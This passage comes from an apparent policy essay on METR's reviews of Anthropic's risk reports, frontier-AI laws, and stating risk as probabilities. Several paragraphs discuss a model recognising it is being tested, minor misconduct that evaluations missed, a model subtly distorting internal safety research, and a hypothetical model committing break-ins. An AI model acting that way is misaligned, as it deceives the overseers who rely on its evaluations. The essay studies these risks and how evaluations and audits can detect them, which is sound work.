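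### What METR concluded

METR has done external reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports, and it has tended to accept the conclusion while disputing the argument. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity, or detection rate, of the alignment assessment. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says these two problems together suggest that similar misconduct might still be undetected.

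METR added, sensibly, that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The running example gives a rough idea of how much such a record lowers the risk. The dangerous model, with three break-ins in a year's million tasks, has a 78% chance of getting through its first month without a break-in. A month without a break-in therefore lowers the risk from 5% to 3.9%, slightly more than passing the example's evaluation does.

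But this evidence arrives only after release, so it can support keeping a model in use and can't justify the original decision to release it, unless the developer releases in stages. It also reveals little about hidden harm, since a model could subtly distort safety research inside Anthropic without causing any publicly known incidents.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws the same distinction between a conclusion and its support. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

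On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

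A reviewer who rejects part of an argument but still accepts its conclusion must have other grounds for confidence. For Opus 4.6, METR named the weeks of public use as one such ground. Two organizations that both rate the risk "low" may be relying on the same clean record, in which case their agreement adds little to a single opinion. Reviewers could show how much their estimate depends on other evidence by giving it twice, once with the developer's tests and once without them.

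A reviewer who sees the evidence may also be unable to share it. METR had much greater access for its study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to go faster. That is a plausible reason to hide training methods, but a poor one for hiding an evaluation's detection rate, its false-alarm rate or the number of past incidents, since none of these would help a rival build a more capable model.

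### What frameworks and laws require

Neither company frameworks nor the main laws require a claim like the one above. Where companies' capability thresholds include a number, it usually isn't a probability of harm. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. The August report also revised the thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Revising a threshold can be reasonable, but the developer should also publish the result under the old threshold.

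Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Maximum probability of harm | Minimum validity for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework with its own thresholds for catastrophic risk; report incidents within 15 days | None | None |
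| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Define risk tiers; estimate the probability and severity of harm | None | None, though evaluations must have "external validity" |

California's law sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two developers could both comply even if one treats probabilities up to 0.01% as immaterial and the other uses a cutoff of 5%.

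The EU code comes closest to setting a validity standard. In the code, external validity means that evaluation results can stand in for the model's behavior outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use, without measuring a correlation or a detection rate. The code also lets developers express risk estimates in words instead of numbers.

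The Illinois audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first required by any state, could matter more than the other state rules. An auditor with access to private records could check a base rate against the list of incidents, or run the evaluation on models with implanted faults. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework will have no standard to check the tests against if the framework doesn't set one.

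Any single minimum validity coefficient would be too strict for some releases and too lax for others, so legislators have a decent reason for not setting one. A law could instead require developers to disclose the parts of the claim, including a measured detection rate or a plain statement that nobody has measured one.

### Numbers or words

People can agree that a risk is "low" or "unlikely" while having different probabilities in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official scales don't fully solve the problem, because they differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%, while US intelligence agencies use it for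 5% to 20%. A developer with a 1% risk threshold might have to hold back a model whose failure was "very unlikely" on either scale.

Explicit probabilities also let a reviewer do the arithmetic. A reviewer can't compare "low" with a threshold of 1%, or multiply "somewhat unlikely" by "likely to be mitigated". Putting a number on each step also shows the developer the combined probability, which may be higher than the words suggested.

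The usual objection to stating a number is that it looks more precise than it is. The 4.2% in the running example depends on an assumed bell curve, a correlation from 18 models, and a base rate that is 2.6% under one reasonable rule and 5% under another. Readers tend to remember the number without these assumptions. The National Academies committee mentioned earlier advised against dollar estimates for a similar reason.

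A dispute about the speed of Anthropic's research shows that accurate numbers can still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speedup from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", where 2 was the company's threshold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

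The data could not have shown whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. In METR's own main analysis of benchmark scores, which included later models, capabilities had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic publicly stated that it was below the threshold, although the estimate straddled it. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it could honestly have written "about 2, with a somewhat less than even chance that we are above it".

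A developer can avoid false precision by publishing the uncertainty along with the number. It can round the estimate and give a range, writing "about 4%, and plausibly 1% to 16%" instead of 4.2%. It can also state its confidence in that range, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it rates the strength of the evidence separately from the probability. For example, it could write "low confidence, because nobody has tested the evaluation on models that recognize it", so that reviewers know where the estimate is most likely to be wrong.

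Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds, because current risk estimates are too unreliable. This compromise avoids deciding a release on the difference between 9% and 11%. But the uncertainty then affects the choice of capability threshold, where fewer people will look for it, so the developer should publish that calculation too.

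Scoring developers' risk forecasts against outcomes gives them a reason to be honest about their numbers. The forecast has to be a probability, because a phrase like "very low" can't be scored. One common rule gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. A developer who puts the risk of serious failure at 0.1% instead of 5% gets a penalty about 0.05 points lower each time a release goes well, and about 3.9 points higher each time one fails. Stating the lower figure therefore reduces the total penalty only if fewer than about one release in 80 fails.

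Judging a developer's forecasts only by serious failures would take far too long. If a developer gave each of 20 releases a 4% risk and the true risk was 10%, there would still be a 12% chance of no failures. The developer should therefore also forecast common misconduct, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Suppose it publishes a range for each of 20 behaviors and expects 80% of the ranges to contain the real rate. If only 8 do, instead of about 16, a reviewer has good reason to widen every range in the developer's next safety case, including the one for serious failure.
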